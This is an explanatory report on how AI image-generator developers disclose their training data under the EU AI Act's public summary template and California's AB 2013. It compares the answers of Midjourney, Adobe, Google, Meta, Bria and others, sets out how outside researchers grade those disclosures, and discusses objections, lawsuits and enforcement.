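- For datasets licensed from rightsholders or their representatives, the developer answers yes or no and ticks the type of content.
- For other private datasets, it gives names only if they are already public knowledge, and otherwise a general description.
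- For crawled material, it gives the crawler's name, purpose and behaviour, the dates of collection, a description of the sites, and a list of the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. A small company lists the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. The form's own example of a domain name is "example.com".
- For user data, it states whether it trained on people's prompts and uploads or on data from its other services.
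- For synthetic data, meaning the output of AI models, it names the models. Captions that an AI model wrote for existing pictures do not count.

Under the 3% rule, a developer would have to use at least 34 public image datasets for none of them to count as large. If it used 33 of equal size, each would make up just over 3% of the total. A developer that used public image datasets but names none of them has therefore either used at least 34 or not answered the question.

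The Commission justifies the uneven detail by the need to protect trade secrets. It requires little about licensed data because it assumes that rightsholders, as parties to the contracts, already know how their work is used. This reasoning holds for a museum that licenses its archive directly to a developer, but less well for an illustrator who sells through a stock library, which can sign on her behalf. The form still counts such a deal as licensed, so she may have neither a contract nor a summary that tells her which generator used her work.

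### What California requires

California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, has required developers to publish a statement about their training data since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 that Californians can use, free or paid, with exceptions for security, aircraft operation and national defence. Developers must update the statement before each new release or substantial modification.

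The act, now section 3111 of the state's Civil Code, lists twelve items: the sources or owners of the datasets, how the data serves the system's purpose, the number of data points (which can be a rough range), their types, whether any are under copyright, trademark or patent, whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets, whether they include personal information, whether they include aggregate consumer information, what cleaning the developer did, when it collected the data, when it first used the datasets, and whether it used synthetic data. The list does not cover crawler names, website names or opt-outs. The act sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to sue under its Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

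California's AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their training data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent, but the EU does not. Midjourney says in its AB 2013 statement that its dataset includes "data that may be protected by copyright and is used under fair use". Microsoft seems to have written one document for both laws, since its EU summary has extra questions that match California's list. Microsoft ticks yes to the question about copyright, trademark and patent.

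Much of the rest is stock wording. Recraft's generator makes vector graphics as well as ordinary images, but its *AB2013 Statement* (2026) follows Midjourney's, from six months earlier, almost sentence for sentence, including the sentence about fair use. One difference is that Midjourney mentions content "crawled from the public web", while Recraft mentions only "publicly accessible repositories". The two companies may have collected their images differently, or an editor may have cut the phrase. Readers learn little about either company's data from wording that fits both equally well.

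A developer subject to both laws tends to write more for the EU. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), which covers the FLUX models for California, is three short paragraphs. It gives the size of the data as "billions of tokens" but does not give the number of images. The company's EU summary for FLUX.3, published less than two months later, is six pages long. It gives a range for the amount of image data and names the company's own models that generated the synthetic images.

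### The answers side by side

Most of the answers in the table come from EU summaries. They include Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Image, Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for Firefly Image Model 5, and Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for FLUX.3. Getty Images offers a generator built on a model from Bria, an Israeli company that licenses its training pictures, so Getty Images' *Summary of Training Content* (2026) is best read with Bria's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). Recraft's row comes from its California statement.

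Google's current image model, Nano Banana 2.1, began to reach the Google Pics editor on 16 November, according to *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026). Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) dates from July and does not list this model. It covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, including two earlier image models, and is the nearest match. The size in Google's row is for text, according to the comparison site *EU AI Act*.

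OpenAI says on its help page *EU AI Act* that it publishes EU summaries. *GPAI Training Transparency*, an index kept by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, lists one for GPT Images 2.0 and one for ChatGPT Images 2.5 Flare. The table instead uses the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document that accompanies the model, so OpenAI's summary may include information that is missing from the row.

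| Generator | Size | Named datasets | Crawling | Named websites | Licensed data | User data | Synthetic data | Level of disclosure reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney V8 family | Over 1 billion images | None | Yes, crawler's name confidential | None; ".com, .org, and .net" | Yes, suppliers confidential | Yes | Yes | Kinds of source |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 (OpenAI) | Not stated | None | Not stated; uses public internet data | None | Data from unnamed partners | Yes | Not stated | Kinds of source |
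| Gemini 3 Pro family (Google) | Over 10 trillion text tokens | None | Yes, crawlers listed by link | None; sectors such as education | Private datasets, unnamed | Yes | Yes | Kinds of source |
| Muse Image (Meta) | Over 10 trillion tokens of image and video | None | Yes, crawlers listed by link | Facebook and Instagram | Yes, unnamed | Yes | Yes | Named websites, Meta's own only |
| MAI-Image-2.6 (Microsoft) | Over 1 billion images | Wikipedia | Yes, Bingbot | None; kinds of website | Yes, unnamed | No | Yes | Named datasets, one only |
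| FLUX.3 (Black Forest Labs) | Over 1 billion images | Egocentric-100K, as an example | No | None | Yes, unnamed | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes | Named datasets, one only |
| Firefly Image Model 5 (Adobe) | Over 1 billion images | OpenImages v7 | No; Adobe searched selected sites | Flickr | Yes, unnamed | No | Yes | Named datasets and websites |
| Getty Images / Bria | 479 million images | None used | No | None | All pictures; Getty named, other partners not | No | No | Kinds of source, plus one named supplier |
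| Recraft | "Billions of images" | None | Not mentioned | None | Yes, unnamed | Yes, by default for individual accounts | Yes | Kinds of source |

No developer in the table scores above the third of the five levels, and those that reach it do so for only one or two sources. The last column measures only how much a developer has disclosed. Getty and Bria report the cleanest sourcing of the nine but still rank near the bottom, because a company that licenses everything can comply with the form's requirements without naming anyone it licenses from.

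The user-data column may be the most practical one for designers, since some of the sketches they upload could belong to clients. Recraft trains on sketches uploaded from individual accounts unless the user changes a setting, but it excludes content from Teams accounts and its API by default.

### Where the answers miss the questions

Midjourney gives only ".com, .org, and .net" when asked for its most-crawled domain names. That answer would fit almost any crawl of the web, since more than 150 million registered addresses end in .com alone. Midjourney answers "Deals are bound by confidentiality obligations" when asked for the name of its crawler. This would make more sense as an answer about suppliers, so perhaps an outside firm does its crawling.

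Midjourney also says that it used public image datasets. Where the form requires the names of the large ones, it writes that its data is "publicly accessible online". This answer doesn't show whether Midjourney should have named the LAION datasets that it used for earlier work. It had to name them if they still made up more than 3% of the public images behind V8, but not if it has dropped them or now uses dozens of small datasets.

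Microsoft at least describes the kinds of website in its top 10% of domains, and says that a "handful of large social platforms and hosts" supply a disproportionate share. It also lists prominent country codes, including .jp, .de and .fr. Microsoft could hardly have written this description without identifying the domains, so it presumably has the list that the form requires and chose not to publish it. The names of the large platforms would be more useful to most illustrators than anything else in the document.

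Microsoft's summary is similarly incomplete on synthetic data. It lists GPT-4o as a model that wrote captions for about 1,000 of the more than one billion images in the training data, but lists no model for the rest.

Google describes its most relevant domains as public websites "across educational, government, legal, and research sectors". A generator that can draw in a dozen illustration styles was probably trained on other kinds of website too, and Google's wording allows for this because it says only that the domains "include" these sectors. Meta answers the domain question with a link to a page about its crawlers. The form has separate boxes for the number of images and the hours of video, but Meta gives a single figure for both in tokens, the small units into which a model cuts its input. Nobody can convert this figure without knowing how many tokens Meta counts per image.

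Adobe answers more directly than most. It names and links to OpenImages v7, a public set of about 9 million openly licensed photographs, and lists Flickr.com as its most relevant domain. It says that it searched selected sites for public-domain pictures and did not crawl. If Adobe listed OpenImages under the 3% rule, because the set exceeded 3% of the public image data, then that data came to less than 300 million pictures, and at least 700 million of Firefly's more than 1 billion came from other sources. This inference fails if Adobe named the dataset voluntarily.

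The summary does not name those other sources. It does not even name Adobe Stock, because the form requires only a yes for licensed data. Adobe also ticks yes for private datasets obtained from third parties outside its licences with rightsholders, but omits the general description that the form requires for them. That omission is awkward for a generator with a reputation for using only licensed data, though the explanation may be mundane, such as public-domain pictures that Adobe bought from an intermediary.

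The question about synthetic data covers only AI-made data that the developer created or had others create. It would not have revealed the Midjourney pictures that Bloomberg found in Firefly's training data in 2024, because pictures that contributors upload to a stock library reach the developer as licensed data.

Black Forest Labs ticks "no" for crawling, so it doesn't have to list domain names. But the company bought data from third parties under confidential agreements, and the form doesn't require it to say how those suppliers got their pictures. If a supplier crawled the web independently, its data would appear in the summary as a "private dataset", which requires only a general description instead of the list of domains required from a developer that does its own crawling. Nothing in the summary shows that Black Forest Labs' suppliers crawled the web, but its description, "confidential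 commercial agreements and data access partnerships", doesn't rule it out. AIAL's *FLUX.3* (2026) identifies that field as needing more detail. The one dataset the company names, Egocentric-100K, consists of video filmed from the wearer's point of view, so naming it gives illustrators no useful information.

OpenAI's system card says the image models learned from public internet data, data from partners, and data that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes the same sentence, with different names, from the system card for the language models o3 and o4-mini. The description therefore contains nothing specific to images.

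### Dates and versions

Several summaries appeared long after the models they describe. In December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI and Google had offered only brief passages in their model cards. Google dates version 1 of its Gemini 3 Pro summary 2 July 2026, about eight months after the model reached the EU market. Bria published the first summary for its FIBO models on 2 August 2026, the day the AI Office's enforcement powers began, although the first model had been on sale since October. Black Forest Labs dates its summary 1 August. Companies seem to have paid more attention to the start of enforcement than to the start of the duty. Midjourney, Meta and Microsoft, however, dated their summaries to within a day of release in the EU.

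The European Commission lets several versions of a model share a summary if their training content is identical, but a developer that trains a version further on new data must declare the addition. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) presents that model as a development of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which the July summary covers, yet AIAL lists 3.6 Flash among 46 models that need a summary and seem to have none. Whether an existing summary can cover Nano Banana 2.1 also depends on whether Google trained it on anything new. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) applies its figures in advance to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle".

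Model cards do not supply the missing information. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, the training data entry only refers to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, a different model. AIAL's list of missing summaries also includes the FLUX.2 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and FIBO 1.5. AIAL calls the list preliminary, and no central register exists to check it against.

A summary can also go out of date while the model's name stays the same. A developer that adds new data should update its summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Midjourney says its model is "continuously trained", and version 1 of its summary dates from 17 March 2026. If the company has trained on new pictures since then, an update was due in September.

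### Opt-outs in EU law and in the answers

Near the end of the EU form, developers describe what they did to find and respect copyright opt-outs. Article 4 of a 2019 EU copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections to find patterns, unless the owner has reserved that right under Article 4(3). For works online, the reservation should be machine-readable. This default favours developers, since an illustrator who does nothing has not opted out. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting opt-outs. Developers also state on the form whether they have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that includes respecting opt-outs.

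The usual machine-readable way to refuse crawlers is robots.txt, whose entries name a crawler and the pages it should not fetch. Midjourney keeps its crawler's name confidential, so an illustrator who wants to stay in search results but out of Midjourney can't write the entry. She could block every crawler with an asterisk, but then search engines would drop her pictures too.

Microsoft names its crawler, but Bingbot collects pages for both search and training, so blocking it also stops collection for search. Microsoft says it also respects certain tags in a page's code, which give finer control. Google has a separate control called Google-Extended that lets a site refuse the use of its pages for training Gemini models. Of the nine developers, Google describes the clearest way to refuse only training.

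Microsoft says that it filtered its crawl using "point-in-time" robots.txt files, which presumably means the files as they stood when the company used the data for training. A refusal that the illustrator adds next month would therefore not affect MAI-Image-2.6. Midjourney says in one place that its crawlers respect robots.txt and in another that it honoured such instructions "where appropriate", without explaining when that is. Meta again links to its crawler page.

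A developer's signature on the Code of Practice is a poor guide to how well it answers when asked which opt-outs it or its suppliers honour. Black Forest Labs has signed, but it replies that its suppliers "implement a variety of measures to comply with applicable laws" and names no opt-outs. Adobe and Getty Images have not signed, but both explain why the question doesn't apply to them. Adobe says it did not rely on the mining exception, and Getty says it did no scraping.

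### Two sets of numbers that look wrong

Most of the developers' answers are too vague to check against each other, but Midjourney and Getty both gave figures for text and images, and each company's figures look odd together. The discussion below is inferred from the published numbers, which neither company comments on in its summary.

On its form, Midjourney ticks the boxes for fewer than 1 billion text tokens and more than 1 billion images. In text, a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Midjourney describes the text as "publicly available text annotations and image captions", yet there is less than one token per image. Even a short caption such as "Fox reading under a lamp" takes about six. At that length, 1 billion tokens would caption at most 167 million images, which is about one in six if Midjourney had just over 1 billion images and a smaller share if it had more.

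There are several possible innocent explanations. Midjourney also lists "textual metadata associated with images" under images, so it may have counted most captions there and only separate text datasets under text. It may have left captions from changing datasets out of the estimate, as the form allows. It may have trained mainly on pictures without captions, as the makers of LLaDA-Image did. Or someone may have ticked the wrong box. The first and last seem most likely, given how closely Midjourney's generator follows detailed prompts. In any case, the summary doesn't show how much caption text the model was trained on, and captions are where an artist's name would appear.

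Getty's figures run the other way. Getty Images reports 479 million images and up to 120 billion tokens of text, which it calls "image data enrichment":

$$\frac{120\ \text{billion tokens}}{479\ \text{million images}}\approx 250\ \text{tokens per image}$$

Getty declares enough text for a full paragraph on each of its half a billion stock photos. Photographers don't write that much about so many photos, so a machine must have written most of the text, yet Getty answers no to the question about synthetic data.

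Bria's explanation, in its summary, is that AI models from other companies captioned its pictures and that the form does not count such captions as synthetic data. Bria is right about the form, so Getty's answer of no is correct. Bria adds that fewer than 100 million images have long, structured captions listing details such as subject, composition, lighting and camera settings, and that the rest have short ones.

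The numbers fit that account. An older model, Bria 3.2, was trained on the same number of images with up to 19.2 billion tokens of text, about 40 per image. If the short captions in the newer set are equally long, 379 million of them total about 15 billion tokens. The remaining 105 billion tokens, spread over 100 million images, average about 1,050 each, or a page or two of text, which is believable for such a detailed record.

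The check shows no contradiction on Getty's part, but developers' answers in the synthetic-data column aren't directly comparable. Microsoft counts AI-written captions as synthetic data, although the form excludes them, while Bria leaves them out, so a yes and a no may partly describe the same practice. Bria does not name the models that wrote its captions, so readers can't find out what data those models were trained on.

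Bria also discloses that its FIBO models contain two parts it did not train. One, from Alibaba, compresses pictures and turns the compressed versions back into pixels. The other, from Hugging Face, converts the prompt into numbers and was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens of web pages, code and other text. Bria says it makes no promise about where the data behind these parts came from. It disclosed this voluntarily, and other developers may well use similar parts without mentioning them. "Fully licensed" therefore describes only 479 million pictures, and a designer should not repeat it to a client as a description of the whole generator.

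### How far to trust a developer's own account

Companies rarely invent answers that make them look worse, so there is little reason to doubt Midjourney when it says that some of its data may be under copyright, or Meta when it says that it trained on public Instagram posts. These admissions are the most valuable part of the documents for designers, who before the two laws would have needed an unguarded interview or a lawsuit to learn the same things.

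Reassuring answers deserve more caution, but they have some value. Microsoft's statement that it used no user data and Adobe's that it did not crawl the web are specific claims. A false one could bring a fine in the EU and would badly damage the company's position in court. However, outsiders cannot test either claim, because the data stays with the company. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly and demand corrections, but according to the European Commission, the office will not check whether a developer used any particular work.

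The vaguest answers carry the least risk for the company. Midjourney described its crawl as ".com, .org, and .net", which no discovery about the crawl could contradict. If a developer names a dataset, people can search it, as they did with LAION, and if it gives exact figures, people can calculate others from them. Fines for incomplete answers could make vagueness riskier, and AIAL reports that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

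Even a careful, honest developer can report only what it knows. Bria says its licensors promise that the pictures are original and made by people, and that it audits them periodically. If a contributor uploaded someone else's picture, Bria could still declare it as licensed in good faith. The studios in *Disney v. Midjourney* get much stronger proof, a sworn declaration and a searchable copy, while an EU summary comes with only a contact address.

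An illustrator can still learn from these documents whether developers used the sites where she posted her fox. Meta says it trained Muse Image on public Instagram posts, and Adobe says it looked on Flickr for images with a public-domain dedication. No developer in the table says whether it used her own portfolio site, so she can only write and ask. The Commission recommends that developers tell owners, on request, whether they scraped and used content from a specific domain. This is voluntary, and Midjourney, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Black Forest Labs and Adobe do not mention such a service in their summaries.

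## How outside reviewers grade the declarations, and how much should be disclosed

Two groups of researchers score what developers publish about their training data. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index compares companies, and the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin grades individual EU summaries. Midjourney ranks at or near the bottom of both.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

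The index covers much more than training data. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025 and scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use. Two team members scored each indicator separately and discussed any disagreement. The companies then saw their draft scores and could respond, which raised the average by nearly ten points.

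Twenty of the indicators are about data, and many of them are easy to meet. A company earns a point for naming its crawler and explaining how to opt out, another for naming its five largest public datasets, and another for giving the size of its data to one significant figure. It can also earn a point for disclosing what it pays for licensed data, or for saying that a contract forbids it to do so.

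The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney (graded on its V7 model) each scored 14. Midjourney got zero on all 34 indicators about what goes into a model, including the 20 on data. It earned five points for its release practices, such as publishing terms of use and a change log, and the other nine mostly for usage rules and similar matters.

Midjourney has since published the documents that California and the EU require, which would probably earn it a few of the 20 points for data. The EU summary lists the broad methods the company used to get its data, and its mention of confidential deals might count toward the indicator on payment. But the summary still doesn't name any crawler, public dataset or website, and it gives the size of the data as a range instead of a specific figure.

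Midjourney is also the only dedicated image generator in the index. Wan and colleagues scored OpenAI and Google on models that produce text, Adobe and Microsoft declined to take part, and Stability AI didn't reply. The index therefore can't help a designer choose between Midjourney and Adobe's Firefly.

### The Trinity College Dublin grades

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) grades each EU summary separately for transparency and usefulness. The transparency grade reflects how fully and clearly the summary provides the information requested on the form. The usefulness grade reflects whether people with an interest in the data, such as rightsholders, could understand the information and act on it.

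An evaluator works through up to 242 questions and marks each answer 1 (sufficient), 0.5 (partly sufficient) or 0 (insufficient). According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, the researchers gave every question a weight from 1 to 25 for its importance. The score is the share of available points that the summary earned:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the mark for question $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The sums include only questions that apply, so a developer that used no synthetic data loses no marks for leaving the follow-up questions blank. If two questions have weights of 25 and 1, a summary that answers only the first scores 96%, and one that answers only the second scores 4%.

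The minimum scores are 95 for an A+, 90 for an A, 80 for a B+, 75 for a B, 60 for a C+, 50 for a C, 40 for a D+ and 25 for a D. Anything lower gets an F. Even a C means the document is "not transparent and useful", according to the lab's key.

In January 2026 the team found only five documents to grade, none of them from OpenAI, Google, Meta or Anthropic. The best was for Apertus, an open Swiss language model. The worst was for Microsoft's language model Phi-4. Its answer to whether Microsoft had trained the model on public data was "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". In early August the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave the summaries an average grade of about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

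These are the grades AIAL listed for image generators in early December 2026:

| Generator | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| FIBO (Bria) | B+ | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | B+ | A+ |
| Firefly (Adobe) | C+ | B+ |
| FLUX.3 (Black Forest Labs) | B | C |
| MAI-Image-2.6 (Microsoft) | C+ | C |
| Gemini 3 Pro family (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT Images 2.0 (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Muse Image (Meta) | C | D+ |
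| Seedream 5.0 Pro (ByteDance) | C | D |
| Midjourney image and video models | D | D+ |

AIAL had found a summary for ChatGPT Images 2.5 Flare but not yet graded it. Its list of missing summaries includes Google's Imagen 4 Fast as well as the FLUX.2 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and FIBO 1.5. The lab complains that developers put summaries in odd places, such as OpenAI's general help page on the AI Act, so some of the missing ones may exist.

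The grades don't follow the five levels of disclosure. Bria names hardly any of its suppliers, yet it has the best grades in the table because the form has so few questions about licensed data. The uneven spread of questions probably also helped FLUX.3 get its B for transparency. Black Forest Labs answered no to crawling, and the framework has 46 questions about crawled data, more than about any other source. A high grade means the developer filled in the applicable parts of the form well, but readers may still know very little about the training pictures.

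Developers can improve quickly, though. Microsoft got a D+ for usefulness on both MAI-Image-2 and MAI-Image-2.5, then a C on version 2.6.

### Firefly's grade, section by section

AIAL also publishes scores for each part of a summary. The AI Accountability Lab's *Adobe Firefly* (2026) gives these percentages:

| Part of the summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Document as a whole | 74.07 | 68.42 |
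| General information | 71.01 | 92.86 |
| Public datasets | 81.29 | 100 |
| Private datasets | 16.52 | Not scored |
| Crawled data | 78.09 | 100 |
| User data | 100 | Not scored |
| Synthetic and other data | 89.47 | 0 |
| Data processing | 100 | 72.73 |
| **Overall** | **71.79 (C+)** | **82.38 (B+)** |

The private datasets include the pictures Adobe licensed. For this part, Adobe scored 0 for clarity and 9.09 for completeness. Its score reached 16.52 only because it got full marks for consistency and correctness, which are easy to earn when a developer discloses almost nothing.

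Adobe's B+ for usefulness doesn't cover private datasets. Adobe apparently wrote too little about them for the graders to judge whether anyone could understand or use the information, so the graders left those questions out of the grade. Bria 3.2 supplied information in the same part and scored 100 for usefulness.

The overall grade is based on weighted questions and doesn't reflect how many images each part of the summary covers. Judging from Adobe's summary, at least 700 million of Firefly's training images came from outside public datasets, many of them probably from Adobe Stock. The worst-scoring part of the summary may therefore cover most of the images. A designer comparing generators would learn more from the rows for private and crawled data than from the overall grade.

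Adobe may have lost some points because Blankvoort and colleagues treat optional fields as compulsory, so that developers who volunteer information score higher. But Adobe also omitted a required description of its other private datasets.

### How far to trust the scores

The index's average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues read as a decline in transparency. Part of the fall must come from the new questions, since 55 of the 100 indicators are new, 36 are reworked and only nine are unchanged. The set of companies also changed, and only seven submitted their own reports, down from 14. But some of the decline is real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the energy used in training, and in 2025 it stopped. Midjourney disclosed nothing about its data, so it would have scored zero on the data questions however they were worded.

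Both methods rely on judgement. Wan and colleagues report that their two scorers agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions, which is respectable. In Dublin, one person scored the first five summaries and a second checked the marks. They recorded no disagreement, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because people who check finished marks tend to accept them. The Dublin researchers also chose the weights themselves and hadn't yet tested the framework with rightsholders, so an A+ for usefulness means only that the researchers thought rightsholders, such as illustrators, could use the document.

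The letter grades can also exaggerate small differences. Bria 3.2 scored 94.74 for usefulness in the paper, an A, and now has an A+ on the website, where that grade starts at 95. A C+, by contrast, covers scores from 60 to just under 75. Mozilla, which campaigns for more disclosure, paid for the work and employs Gahntz, but the lab publishes its questions, weights and section scores, so readers can redo the grading.

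A more serious limitation is that neither group compares the declarations with the data. The Dublin team assumes that an answer is correct unless the summary contradicts itself. A developer that falsely denied crawling would avoid most of the 46 questions about crawling and might well get a higher grade. The grades would not reveal this, though nothing suggests that any developer in the table has done it.

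### What people would do with more disclosure

Disclosure is most directly useful for enforcing rights. In *Like Company v Google Ireland*, a Hungarian press publisher is suing over the Gemini chatbot, and the national court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether training on the publisher's articles was lawful. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court on 3 November to treat the training questions as hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained on those articles. His opinion doesn't bind the judges, but it shows how a claimant can fail to get an answer about training without proof that her work was used. An illustrator who only suspects that a generator was trained on her fox illustration has no such proof.

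*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) adds that copyright owners can't check whether developers respected their opt-outs, and that privacy regulators can't assess whether a model learned from sensitive data. Outsiders found abuse images in LAION-5B and passports in CommonPool only because both datasets were public.

Buyers could also make an informed choice between generators. Bensamoun and Ferreira (2024) presented a report on the EU's disclosure form to France's advisory council on copyright in December. Its cover picture came from Midjourney, which still scored zero on data disclosure a year later. The council's designers might have picked Midjourney anyway, but they had very little information for comparing generators.

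These uses require different levels of disclosure. A buyer only needs to know what kinds of sources the developer used and the terms on which it got them. An illustrator needs to know whether her own pictures were used. An auditor needs access to the data, but the data doesn't have to be public. Much of the dispute is about publishing a complete list of the training data, which neither the buyer nor the illustrator strictly needs.

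### Objections and replies

Developers' main objection is that their data is a trade secret. Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (June 2024) called this data one of the industry's "most closely guarded secrets". The objection is sound for some details. A rival who knew every filter setting and the exact share of each source could skip months of experiments, and one who had a list of licensing partners would know whose archives to bid for. But any rival can crawl the same public web, and few engineers would be surprised to learn that a competitor had used Pinterest.

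IBM earned all 34 points for what goes into a model, including the one for licensed sources, and Wan and colleagues conclude from this that secrecy is largely a company's choice. IBM is a favorable example for that conclusion, because it sells to businesses that value documentation and its scored model produces only text. Even so, trade secrecy is a much stronger reason not to publish a model's recipe than not to name websites or tell an illustrator whether one picture was in the data.

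Blankvoort and colleagues respond to the objection about cost by arguing that small teams of researchers and open-source developers have produced good summaries, so rich companies can too. This is convincing for a summary, but not for a full list of images with their creators and rights. A web crawl rarely records either, so somebody would have to research them for a billion pictures. Naming the main websites takes little work if the developer has kept the addresses.

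Privacy is a strong objection to publishing a list of items. LAION's list included photographs from the artist Lapine's medical file, and a commercial crawl probably contains similar material. But a developer can name a large hosting platform without exposing anyone on it. Secrecy also harms the people in the pictures, who can't ask a developer to delete photographs they don't know it has.

Wan and colleagues name copyright lawsuits as a reason why companies disclose so little. Artists did sue the developers whose data they could search, while developers with private collections faced fewer claims. Even a lawful developer has reason to worry, since a winning defence can take years and a great deal of money. Requiring every developer to disclose would stop the most open one from being the only target. Lawsuits would still follow, but if a developer has infringed someone's rights, opposing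 disclosure for this reason amounts to arguing that the owner should not find out.

### xAI's case against California

xAI, the developer of Grok, took the trade-secret argument to court. In December 2025 it sued California's attorney general to stop AB 2013, days before the law took effect. It argued that forced disclosure would destroy the value of its trade secrets, which the US Constitution protects as property, and that the state was compelling it to speak. It also called the law too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Such a refusal means that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and it doesn't settle the constitutional questions.

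The statements that developers have published so far make xAI's fears look exaggerated. No rival could rebuild a dataset from the stock sentences that appear in both Midjourney's and Recraft's statements. xAI could answer that it fears a stricter reading of the law, under which a "summary" would have to identify each dataset. Requiring less disclosure makes the law easier for California to defend but less informative for illustrators.

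xAI has meanwhile published a summary for Grok 4.5 under the EU rules. AIAL gave it a C for both transparency and usefulness, a better result than Midjourney's.

### Answers without a public list

Several proposals would let copyright owners ask about a particular work. In the United States, the TRAIN Act, a bill that Senator Peter Welch introduced in 2024, would let a copyright owner subpoena a developer's relevant training records if she believed in good faith that the developer had used her work. If the developer ignored the subpoena, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise, which would give it a reason to answer.

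On 10 March, the European Parliament passed a resolution urging new rules to protect creative works from AI training (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright*, 2026). The resolution also asks developers for an itemised list of the protected works they used, but it has no legal force.

Answering such questions could be cheaper than developers suggest. A developer that kept the fingerprints it used to remove duplicates could compare them with a picture that an owner submits:

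1. The illustrator uploads the fox and shows that she owns it.
2. The developer computes the picture's fingerprint and searches for close matches in the training data.
3. It tells her whether it found any, and ideally from which websites.

A search like this would find the enlarged copy on the wallpaper site as well as the original, without exposing anyone else's pictures. A competitor could try to map the dataset by submitting millions of images, but requiring proof of ownership and limiting requests would make that difficult. The illustrator would still have to trust the developer to report the result accurately.

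A confidential audit would remove that last weakness, because an independent reviewer would examine the data and publish only conclusions. *Disney v. Midjourney* shows that a developer can hand over its complete training data under secrecy, with an inventory and a sworn statement. Outside a lawsuit, an auditor would more likely check a random sample. If it examined $n$ pictures and found a licence for all of them, it could be 95% confident that the unlicensed share $p$ was below a simple limit:

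$$p<\frac{3}{n}$$

With 10,000 pictures, the limit is 0.03%, so a collection of 1 billion could still contain up to 300,000 unlicensed pictures. An audit could therefore support a developer's general claim that its data is licensed. That is useful to a designer who has to reassure a client, but the audit would give the illustrator almost no information about her fox.

A much smaller sample can reveal a more common problem. About 5% of Firefly's training images in 2024 were AI-made. A random sample of 100 would have had a 99.4% chance of including at least one, although the auditor would also have had to recognise it as AI-made.

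Certification already exists on a small scale. Fairly Trained, a non-profit that former Stability AI executive Ed Newton-Rex launched in January 2024, certifies generative models trained only on material that the developer licensed or owned, or that was in the public domain or under a suitable open licence. Bria was among the first nine companies to get the certificate, and most of the others made music.

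A Fairly Trained certificate is easier for a client to understand than an EU summary, and the developer can keep its suppliers' names private. But Fairly Trained bases its decision on the developer's written account of its sources and procedures, so the certificate is weaker evidence than an audit of the files. Certification is also voluntary, and a developer that relied on scraping cannot qualify, so the scheme identifies some careful developers but provides no information about the rest.

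### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission can now evaluate models and restrict their access to the market, in addition to imposing fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. That week, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the requests went to developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The article doesn't name the companies, so it is unclear whether any of them make image generators. If a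 company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for failing to reply.

By these criteria, a developer that had published a vague summary and answered the informal questions would not have received a request. Midjourney's disclosure of ".com, .org, and .net" may have been enough to keep it out of the first round, though the Commission can still demand corrections later.

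The AI Office has also opened complaint and whistleblower tools, according to Mätzler. The whistleblower tool could be especially valuable, because an employee who has seen the data can report a false answer that outside graders would miss.

AIAL's count of published summaries rose from 39 in early August to 80 in early December. Its list of missing summaries also grew, from 20 to 46, presumably because developers kept releasing models and the lab kept looking. The rules may change too. The Commission held a consultation on copyright and AI that closed on 3 November, as The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) reported. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the open licences, asks in *Key Issues* (2026) for an EU register of opt-outs and for best practices on filling in the summary. If developers had to check the register,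 an illustrator could opt out once for all her pictures, including copies on other people's sites.

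## Whether tests on a model can reveal what it was trained on

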